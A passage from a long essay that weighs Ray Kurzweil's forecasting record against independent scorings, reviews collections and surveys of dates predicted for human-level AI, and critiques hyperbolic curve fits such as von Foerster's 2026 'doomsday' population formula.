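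Kurzweil defends the extra year or two by pointing out that his critics think he is off by decades or centuries, or that what he predicts will never happen. He gives the example of a computer that fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He would lose his bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, but he thinks his vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

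That is reasonable if the argument is about whether machines will ever pass, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants a date. Kurzweil explains in the same essay that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. An inventor who launches a product four years before the necessary parts exist has timed it badly.

Kurzweil also complains that critics pick out a handful of failures. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and left out nearly all the others. Kurzweil is right that this is a bad way to measure a record. Someone other than Kurzweil should score every prediction.

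### Other people's scores

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He asked nine volunteers from LessWrong to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work, rated 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

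In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 judgements on 105 statements from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. All the volunteers agreed that five statements were plainly false. Nearly all of those concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so good that you could not tell whether the other person was in the room. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

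Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, got the lowest figure. From a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%, he found 4 right out of the 59 he could rate.

| Who judged | What they judged | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct | 2% |
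| Armstrong's first volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true | 57% |
| Armstrong's second volunteers | 105 predictions for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true | 67% |
| Luu | 59 predictions, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% | 93% |

Luu also objected to Armstrong's figures. The 12% for 2019 is a share of all the votes, and volunteers could skip any statement, so it doesn't measure how many predictions came true. Luu averaged the votes for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 were closer to "true" than to any other answer. He took this as a sign that the real score was nearer 3%. But the same method puts only 32 statements, or 30%, closest to "false", although 52% of the votes were for "false". The other 70 lie in between. Averaging moves results towards the middle whenever volunteers disagree,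 so Luu's 3% is about as misleading as the 12% if quoted alone.

His complaint about the 2009 exercise is stronger. Only two people rated more than half of the 172 statements, and each statement received about three ratings on average. That is too little data to make much of the difference between 42% and, say, 50%.

### Three sentences about gadgets

Kurzweil and Luu disagree, for example, about Kurzweil's prediction for 2009 that "Cables are disappearing." Kurzweil marked it correct because he had not said they would be gone, while Luu marked it wrong because they were not close to gone even in 2022. Kurzweil is right on the wording alone, since wireless mice, printers and headsets were spreading at the time. But a prediction that something will have begun is very easy to satisfy. Kurzweil also predicted that the cables between computers and their accessories would have almost completely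 disappeared by 2019, which was wrong, as they were still common.

Kurzweil also wrote, "Computer displays built into eyeglasses are also used." He marked this correct because some American soldiers wore such displays and a few companies sold them. Luu marked it wrong because pilots already had helmet-mounted displays in 1999. If such limited use is enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it. Its likelihood ratio, as the previous section uses the term, is then 1, because a good forecaster and a bad one would both have been right.

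The third sentence, "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition", is the clearest because it makes a claim about a quantity. It is false on any reading, since most text in 2009 was not dictated. Kurzweil conceded this but graded himself "partially correct", pointing to a popular dictation app that had just appeared on the iPhone.

Kurzweil tends to interpret his predictions in his own favor. To show that people typically had a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counted the processors in their printers and headsets, and noted that each new chip would soon contain several more "computers". He also counted music players as portable computers, which helped him claim that most portable computers had no keyboard. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil calls anything you can buy "common", however few people own it.

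Volunteers can be wrong too. They may not know how far a technology has spread, and an unfriendly rater may read a vague prediction in the way that makes it false. Someone proposed checking for vagueness by giving half the raters the opposite of each prediction. If people call both "X will be common" and "X will not be common" true, the predictions seem true mostly because of their wording, as horoscopes do.

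### How many predictions are there?

Kurzweil's success rate also depends on how his predictions are divided up. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total. He later divided the same material into 147 predictions and Armstrong divided it into 172, and each division gives a different percentage for the same outcomes.

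Armstrong's list includes Kurzweil's statements that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and that "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." A volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got one of the two right even though the road system he predicted did not exist, because he had added that most local roads would not be part of it.

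Luu, by contrast, requires every part of a prediction to be true. He marked down the claim that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019, because genetic algorithms, which solve problems by a kind of simulated breeding, never became important. That rule is defensible for grading sentences, but it is a poor guide to how well Kurzweil understood AI. Neural networks became the basis of almost the whole field, which few people would have predicted in 1999.

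The predictions are not independent either. If computing gets cheaper as fast as Kurzweil expected, laptops, telephones and supercomputers all improve together, and what is really one correct prediction counts as several. A commenter gave the extreme example of a forecaster who makes a thousand predictions about computer performance in a thousand consecutive minutes. Those predictions would almost certainly all be right or all be wrong.

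We also don't know what score a sensible person would have got by guessing. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were fairly specific. Luu replied that the correct predictions were mostly dull. For example, Kurzweil correctly predicted that the world economy would not collapse and that deaf people would use cochlear implants, which they were already using in 1999. Luu argues that boldness should earn credit only when the bold predictions are the ones that come true. That seems correct, though his list leaves out some of Kurzweil's better predictions. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

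### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil is one forecaster, and the gadgets he predicted are a long way from superhuman intelligence. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined many people's predictions about AI itself. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Sotala worked, had collected 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI, by which Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

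Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50% chance if a forecaster stated one. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had predicted machines slightly below or well above human level. This method makes very different predictions comparable, but it loses a lot of information. For example, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, which has passed, although the range doesn't end for another four years.

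The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but the most common prediction was that AI would arrive in about twenty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed it between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and they looked much like the ones that were still open.

Armstrong and Sotala rejected the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die, so that it can save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This matters for transhumanists because critics often explain their dates by their wish to live for ever. That wish may well influence individual forecasters, but the law does not describe forecasters as a group.

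The other common suspicion is that forecasters choose twenty years because it is convenient, close enough to make their work important but too far away for anyone to hold them to it during their careers. The cluster of predictions around twenty years is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If AI depends on a lucky insight, like rolling the 20-sided die from the previous section once a year, an honest forecaster could say "twenty years" in 1970 and again in 2010, but couldn't name a particular year with any confidence.

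### An error in the spreadsheet

The study's most quoted result was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable, which suggested that people who worked on AI knew nothing useful about when it would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, explained that a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant had led to the false conclusion. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

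The correction invalidates every comparison between the two groups, including the finding that both favoured a date about twenty years away. It does not affect the total of 34 in 95 or the result about life expectancy, because neither depends on who was labelled an expert.

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, then cleaned up the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* keeps only 65 of the 95 predictions. The median date is still 2030, but the average moved from 2040 to 2046, mostly because a few people gave very distant dates. AI Impacts did not repeat the original tests on the smaller set, so the twenty-year cluster is best treated as approximate.

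When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, they turned out to differ a great deal. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these median dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Forecasters | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

Futurists and AGI researchers gave similar dates, and both groups expected success much sooner than other AI researchers did. The AGI researchers may have known more, but the field would attract optimists even if they didn't, because someone who thinks AGI is eighty years away is unlikely to spend a career on it. The table can't show which explanation is right, and only the arrival of human-level AI, or its failure to arrive, will show which group was closer.

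Armstrong and Sotala had another reason for doubting experts, which the correction doesn't affect. Psychologists have found that expert judgement tends to be good when the task repeats and the expert soon learns whether she was right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI does it once and may die before learning the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between grind, which is a large amount of known work, and insight, which requires a new idea. People can estimate roughly how long grind will take, which is why video games usually come out within a year or two of the planned date, but nobody can estimate when a missing idea will arrive. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem, and they at least know what the problem is.

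### Do the dates keep receding?

A common joke is that AI has been twenty years away for seventy years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* offers a rough test of this, the correlation between the date of a prediction and the number of years it gave until AI. The correlation would be strongly negative if forecasters had always named the same year, because the wait would have shrunk as time passed. It would be about zero if they had always said "twenty years". AI Impacts found 0.13, which is much closer to the second pattern. However, most of the predictions came from the last decade or two before the analysis, and AI Impacts warned that they reveal little about the long run.

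The joke also exaggerates how optimistic people used to be. The collection contains only six predictions from before 1980, all on the optimistic side. But in the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala counted his whole survey as a single prediction. Bold predictions are more likely to be published and remembered than a survey answer of "more than fifty years."

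Surveys that repeat the same question are better for seeing whether people change their minds. In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, several of them from AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question was when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060, so the date moved thirteen years closer in about one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and researchers may well have revised their opinions after seeing them.

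The same survey suggests that the researchers did not hold those opinions very firmly. Another question asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answer should be nearly the same as the one for tasks, but the researchers gave 2116, which is 69 years later. The gap between the two answers is about five times as large as the shift in their forecast over an exceptionally eventful year in AI.

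The 2047 date therefore shouldn't be read as the considered view of a profession. The direction of the change means more than the year, since both questions stayed roughly the same and both answers moved earlier. In 2022, the date for occupations was 2164. But neither question is about the Singularity. A machine could do every job better than a person without making the world impossible to understand, as Vinge's Singularity would.

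Sandkühler and colleagues also asked about smaller achievements, which may prove more useful. The researchers they surveyed thought several of these, including building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model, had at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. Questions like these give forecasters the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. By 2036, forecasters will be able to compare many of the researchers' short-range answers with events and see whether they were early or late on average.

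### A date that stays put

Kurzweil, by contrast, has not changed his date. In 1999 he predicted human-level machines for 2029, and he repeated that date in 2010 and 2024, although what he expects of the machines has changed. A forecaster has no reason to change a date if each year's data still fit the trend it was based on.

But he would have to notice if the world fell behind his predictions, and his generous grading makes that harder. If he counts eyeglass displays on a few soldiers as a success, and gives partial credit to a claim about most of the world's text because of an app that has just come out, he will find very little in the record to show that he is running late. Armstrong's volunteers found that the predictions for 2019 had gone considerably worse than those for 2009. A forecaster who accepted that result would probably push his later dates back by some years, or at least give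 wider ranges.

Luu thinks this is typical. The futurists he reviewed rarely examined their mistakes and went on using the same method, while the better forecasters tended to be hard on themselves. Steve Yegge, an engineer who made predictions about the software industry, scored himself lower than the 50% Luu had given him. Kurzweil does revise some dates. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. Luu points out that the predicted date moved back by more than a year for each year that passed.

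### From gadgets to minds

His record with portable computers is some evidence that he understood how quickly electronics would get smaller and cheaper. But engineers in 1999 could already see most of the parts such computers would need, so he was predicting how fast steady engineering work would progress. People disagree about whether human-level AI also needs only that kind of work, and correct predictions about wireless internet can't settle the question.

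Kurzweil's record suggests trusting the first of his two main dates, 2029, noticeably more than the second, 2045. A commenter who had graded his earlier predictions observed that he tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and does much better with software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation in ordinary conversation all arrived, though often later than he said, while computers made of carbon nanotubes did not. His 2029 prediction is about software, but his 2045 prediction needs machines the size of a blood cell to work safely inside the brain, which is the kind of prediction he has most often got wrong.

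His predictions also did worse when he looked further ahead. The volunteers judged 42% of them true or weakly true at about ten years, and 24% at twenty. The raters and the statements were different, so the drop is not a precise measurement, but a drop is what one would expect. The 2045 date was forty years away when he published it in *The Singularity Is Near*.

Some readers have tried to correct for Kurzweil's optimism. One suggestion is that he is right about what will happen but ten years early, which would put human-level machines in 2039 and the Singularity in 2055. Another is that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would mean 2059 and 2085, counting from the books in which he gave the dates. Neither rule fits very well. A computer beat the world chess champion a year before his deadline, while convincing virtual touch still barely exists. Language models have also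 made his 2029 date for human-level machines look much less eccentric than when he chose it.

The margin of error Kurzweil allows himself is smaller than any of these corrections. He has said he would be essentially correct if a machine passed the Turing test in 2033. If none has passed by 2036, the prediction will have failed even by the standard he used to rate his own predictions 86% correct.

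## Can growth curves give a date?

Kurzweil bases both of his main dates on a graph of how much computing a dollar buys. He collected prices and speeds for machines going back to the American census of 1890, and he thinks the trend is regular enough to extend by decades. Other people have fitted curves to world population, share prices and counts of AI papers, and got dates from 2026 to 2078. The earliest, 13 November 2026, has already passed.

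### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out the theory behind his graph in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In any evolutionary process, he argued, each stage produces the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. The first cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web went from nothing to worldwide use in about a decade. As a technology gets cheaper, people also put more money into it, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

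Kurzweil grants that no single method improves indefinitely. Progress in shrinking the transistors on a chip, for example, follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. But he argues that a new method takes over when the old one reaches its limits, so overall performance keeps growing exponentially. By his count, integrated circuits are the fifth method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

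The general form of the law is very hard to test because nobody has a unit for technical progress. Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Progress in computing can be measured by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. When Kurzweil plotted 49 machines this way, the figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

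The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains a small model of why this should happen. V is the computing power a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁W  
dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to spending times computing power, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

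The result depends almost entirely on the second equation, which assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries became harder in proportion to W, the equation would be dW/dt = c₂V/W, which is a constant, so knowledge would grow in a straight line. Kurzweil considers his model conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. That may well be true of circuit design, but he built it into the model, so the model can't be evidence for it.

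### From $1,000 of computing to 2045

To get from computers to minds, Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each region of the brain does. Simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. He then fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines:

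calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's hardware curve reaches 10¹⁶ in about 2023. He calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he expected most of the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasoning from the book. Brain-scanner resolution was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were doubling about as fast, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He concluded that hardware and software would both be ready by the end of the 2020s, and that a computer would then pass the Turing test.

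Kurzweil's argument for 2045 starts from the combined capacity of all living human brains, which he put at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, so the machines made each year would match that combined capacity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered only the mid-2040s level large enough to count as the Singularity.

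| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023 | The curve, if the trend continues |
| A human brain performs 10¹⁶ | A separate estimate, a thousand times lower than Kurzweil's figure for a detailed simulation |
| Human-level software is ready by 2029 | Growth in brain-scanning data, which he did not convert into a date for software |
| A year's new computers match all human brains in the early 2030s | The curve, plus a forecast of spending |
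| A billion times that capacity brings the Singularity in the mid-2040s | Kurzweil's opinion of how much is enough |

AI Impacts objects mainly to the last step. A billion times the capacity of the human race might make sense as an upper limit, by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but it is unclear why matching the human race would not be disruptive already. With that lower threshold, the same curve gives a Singularity in the early 2030s. The book is also inconsistent about the later date, since in its appendix $1,000 buys the capacity of the human race in about 2049.

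Kurzweil wrote that an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his dates by relatively few years. By his formula, if a brain needed 10¹⁹ calculations per second, $1,000 of computing would match it in about 2031 instead of 2023. But the delay is that short only if computing power per dollar doubles in less than a year. If it doubles every two and a half years, the same thousandfold error would add 25 years.

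### Has computing kept to the curve?

Prices of graphics cards, the consumer version of the chips that run AI models, give a rough check on Kurzweil's formula. Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and rates it at about 105 trillion calculations per second with ordinary 32-bit numbers. That is roughly 5 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000, not counting the cost of the rest of the computer. The formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, a thousand times more.

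This comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil. Neural networks tolerate very coarse arithmetic, and he said in 2001 that from 2000 onwards he was counting the simpler calculations they need. With 4-bit numbers, and a shortcut that skips some of the zeros, Nvidia advertises about 3,350 trillion calculations per second for the same card. That is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second for $1,000, still short by a factor of 30. Adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. By his formula, computing should have reached the 32-bit figure in about 2016 and the 4-bit figure in about 2020, so it is roughly five to ten years behind schedule.

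The growth rate depends even more on what you count. Nvidia's GTX 1080 of May 2016 cost $599 and performed about 9 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. From that card to the new one, 32-bit calculations per dollar rose about three and a half times, doubling roughly every five years. Comparing the new card's 4-bit figure with the old card's 32-bit one gives a gain of about 110-fold, a doubling every fifteen months. Kurzweil's formula required a gain of about 600-fold. Chipmakers also can't repeat the reduction from 32 bits to 4, because only 4 bits remain. Two cards are not a proper price series, but the gap between the two growth rates is too large for the choice of cards to explain.

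His forecast for large machines did better. He expected supercomputers to reach the capacity of a human brain by 2010, and Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in November 2011, but human-level AI did not follow. If that speed is enough, the best-funded laboratories have had adequate hardware for about fifteen years and did not need to wait for $1,000 computers to reach it. That counts against using the curve to predict when human-level AI will arrive at all. Yudkowsky made the same point more rudely in a comment under *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

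### Three curves that look alike

Even if someone finds a better quantity to plot, its curve could have any of several shapes, and only some of them imply a date.

| Growth | Rate of change | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dx/dt = rx | x = x₀e^(rt) |
| Logistic | dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) | x = K/(1 + Ae^(−rt)) |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = x²/C | x = C/(T − t) |

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time and never reaches infinity. Logistic growth, the simplest S-curve, is almost exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K. The parameter A sets how far below the ceiling it starts. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at the date T.

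Kurzweil's double exponential has no such date either. His appendix considers equations that have one but rejects them, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks a double exponential fits the data. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), his reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, he explained that the singularity metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point of infinity. So 2045 is a point he chose on a smooth curve.

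One of Aaronson's readers complained that this isn't a singularity. Aaronson replied that you might get a literal one if progress comes in bursts and the bursts keep getting shorter. That depends on how they shorten. If each burst takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in the series Yudkowsky gave the Extropians. If the length of a burst halves every decade, as Kurzweil describes it, the bursts become very short, but only finitely many fit into any finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, gives the general condition for a singularity when improvement feeds on itself, which is that the time for one trip round the feedback loop has to shrink rapidly towards zero. If that time is fixed, no size of improvement is enough.

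In hyperbolic growth, a quantity x doubles each time the years left until T, the date when x would become infinite, fall by half. The doubling time is therefore half the time left. If T is 2045, x is growing at 1/19, or 5.3%, a year in 2026, with 19 years left. By 2036, with 9 years left, x has grown by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11. Exponential growth from the same starting rate would multiply x by e^(10/19), or 1.69, over those ten years.

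| Year | Hyperbolic growth since 2026 | Exponential growth since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 2036 | 2.11 | 1.69 |
| 2041 | 4.75 | 2.20 |
| 2044 | 19 | 2.58 |

After five years the two curves differ by only 4%. The gap reaches 25% in 2036 if the exponential keeps its 2026 growth rate, but an analyst in 2036 would fit a new exponential to the ten years of data. An exponential growing at about 7.5% a year also reaches 2.11 in 2036, and it stays within about 7% of the hyperbola throughout the decade. Over the next nine years, the hyperbola goes to infinity while this exponential only doubles.

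The early part of an S-curve is just as hard to distinguish from an exponential. Suppose a logistic curve starts at 1% of its ceiling and an exponential starts at the same value with the same r. When the exponential has grown tenfold, the logistic is only 8% below it, so a measurement error of that size is enough to hide the ceiling. When the exponential has grown a hundredfold, the logistic is at half the exponential's value and the difference is obvious.

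A noisy ten-year series can give a decent estimate of the current growth rate without showing the shape of the curve. Data on AI time horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete, have the same problem. Even showing that growth is faster than exponential isn't enough to fix a date, because the date depends on how much faster it is. If dx/dt is proportional to x^a, any a above 1 makes x reach infinity in a finite time, which is 1/((a − 1)g) years when x is growing at a rate g. For something growing at 5% a year, that is 20 years if a = 2 and 200 years if a = 1.1.

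### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known date from a hyperbola is older than any of Kurzweil's. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a difference between people and fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so a larger population grows more slowly. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at keeping its members alive and grow faster. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ and fitted

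N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The typical error was about 7%, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people had always found ways to feed themselves, so our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They were partly joking, and Time reported that von Foerster did not believe in an infinite population. He wanted governments to take birth control seriously.

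The date also seemed to become more certain with time. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This narrowing doesn't confirm the date, because it happens whenever a hyperbola is fitted to data that has so far followed one, and the growth can still stop the year after the data ends.

The table compares their formula with the dates that Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, give for each successive billion in world population, and with a recent figure from the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

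| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6 billion |
| Start of 2026 | About 200 billion | About 8.3 billion |

In 1974 the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population only began to fall below its predictions in about 1993.

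The growth rate showed much earlier that the formula was failing. From 1960 to 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7%. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by 1.7% when the formula required 2.2%, and from 1987 to 1999 by 1.5% when the formula required 3%. Someone watching only the total in 1987 would have thought doomsday was on course, more than a decade after growth had started to slow. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian article, puts the peak growth rate in the early 1960s, so von Foerster's picture stopped being right around the time he published it.

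The formula failed because people had fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The rate has since fallen to slightly less than half that level, mostly without such a mechanism, as child mortality fell, contraception spread and families moved to cities. UA.News covered the predicted date in *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

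Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats this as a cancelled singularity. More people had produced more inventions, which had allowed the population to grow further, until new inventions stopped leading to more people. He suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers without requiring more births. Hyperbolic growth could then resume in another quantity, such as economic output. But estimating a date would require new data, because the loop would have different parts and there would be no reason to expect it to run at the old speed.

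### Later fits, later dates

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette, two geophysicists at the University of California, found that population and world output had both grown faster than exponentially for most of two thousand years. They knew that population growth had already slowed, but still put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years.

"Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices" acknowledges that the data fix the date only weakly, because many different curves fit almost equally well. Curves with the date set at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all match the population record reasonably well. When the date was not set in advance, a simple formula gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones share index and 2067 for the S&P. To narrow this down, the paper adds oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, and gets 2052, plus or minus ten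 years. The extra terms may describe something real, but they also give the curve more freedom to follow accidents in the data. The ten-year margin allows for noise around the chosen formula, but not for the chance that the formula is wrong.

Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity in their formula as an abrupt change of regime, since growth in a real system would level off before the population became infinite. They therefore read the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the change had begun. This is possible, but if faster growth means the singularity is approaching and slower growth means it has started, population figures can no longer count as evidence against the theory.

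Newer data has not made the population date any firmer. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page that lets readers adjust von Foerster's curve, shows that a curve with an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday in about 2100 fits reasonably well.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking post by Cam Pedersen from February 2026, is the most recent curve fit to name a day. It fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and predicts a Tuesday in 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. The measures are scores on a test of general knowledge, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that an AI assistant writes, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For the first four, the fit improves the later the singularity is placed, so the best date is the latest one the search allows. Only the paper count has a finite best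 date, so it alone determines the prediction. The date therefore did not change when Pedersen later corrected three of the test scores.

He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating. His joke about excitement is fair, but his data don't show that machines are improving at a constant rate. He took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting, so a straight line in that fit means exponential growth. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they could not have gone to infinity however much the machines improved. He is open about all his steps, though, and readers of more serious forecasts of this kind could usefully ask how many of the data series would give a date on their own.

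### Ceilings and brakes

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, thinks the search for a date is mistaken. In a chapter of Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, he argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be an S-curve, and that once a trend visibly bends away from its exponential, only about ten times as much growth is left. The logistic above explains the factor of ten, since it is 8% below its exponential at about 9% of its ceiling. Modis also thinks societies rein in runaway trends without anyone planning it, and gives population as one example.

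Kurzweil would accept the S-curves, since his law is made of them. He and Modis disagree about whether another will always follow, and four successful handovers from one curve to the next in computing are not many to generalise from. Modis's factor of ten applies only once the bend is visible. While a trend still fits an exponential, you can say only that it has probably covered less than a tenth of the distance to its ceiling, which could be a thousand times higher than the current level.

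Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, criticised the software half of Kurzweil's argument in a 2011 essay with Mark Greaves in *Technology Review*, which AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises. The essay argues that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software has to come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from a way of duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in science, but he expected progress to slow instead because of what he called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists look at a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more they have to know before the next step. In Kurzweil's model, this would mean that c₂ falls as W rises.

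*Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) argues mainly that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because its design has to fit into the genome. Without repetition, the human genome comes to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concerns the brain. That is no bigger than many ordinary programs, so Kurzweil concludes that the brain must use the same few patterns over and over. He also denies that software improves slowly. On one planning problem, computers became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from better processors and 43,000 from better algorithms.

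The genome argument sets a maximum length for the instructions for growing a brain, but it doesn't show how much time people will need to work out what the brain does. A short program can behave in ways that take years to understand, and the genome relies on cells that can already read it. The planning problem is better evidence that software can improve quickly, though its goal was clear from the start and programmers could measure every gain.

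Since 2011 AI has mostly taken the third of Allen's routes. Developers have made great progress by training networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without a detailed theory of the brain. In 2001 Kurzweil mentioned that computers might learn by reading the world's literature, but he found reverse engineering the brain more compelling. The complexity brake has therefore not held back machine intelligence as Allen expected, and Kurzweil's brain-scanning data turned out to be the wrong basis for predicting when the software would arrive. The brake still matters for the 2045 date, because designers of brain implants need to understand the brain and can't get around that by training a network on text.

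## Which tests of machine intelligence could settle anything by 2036?

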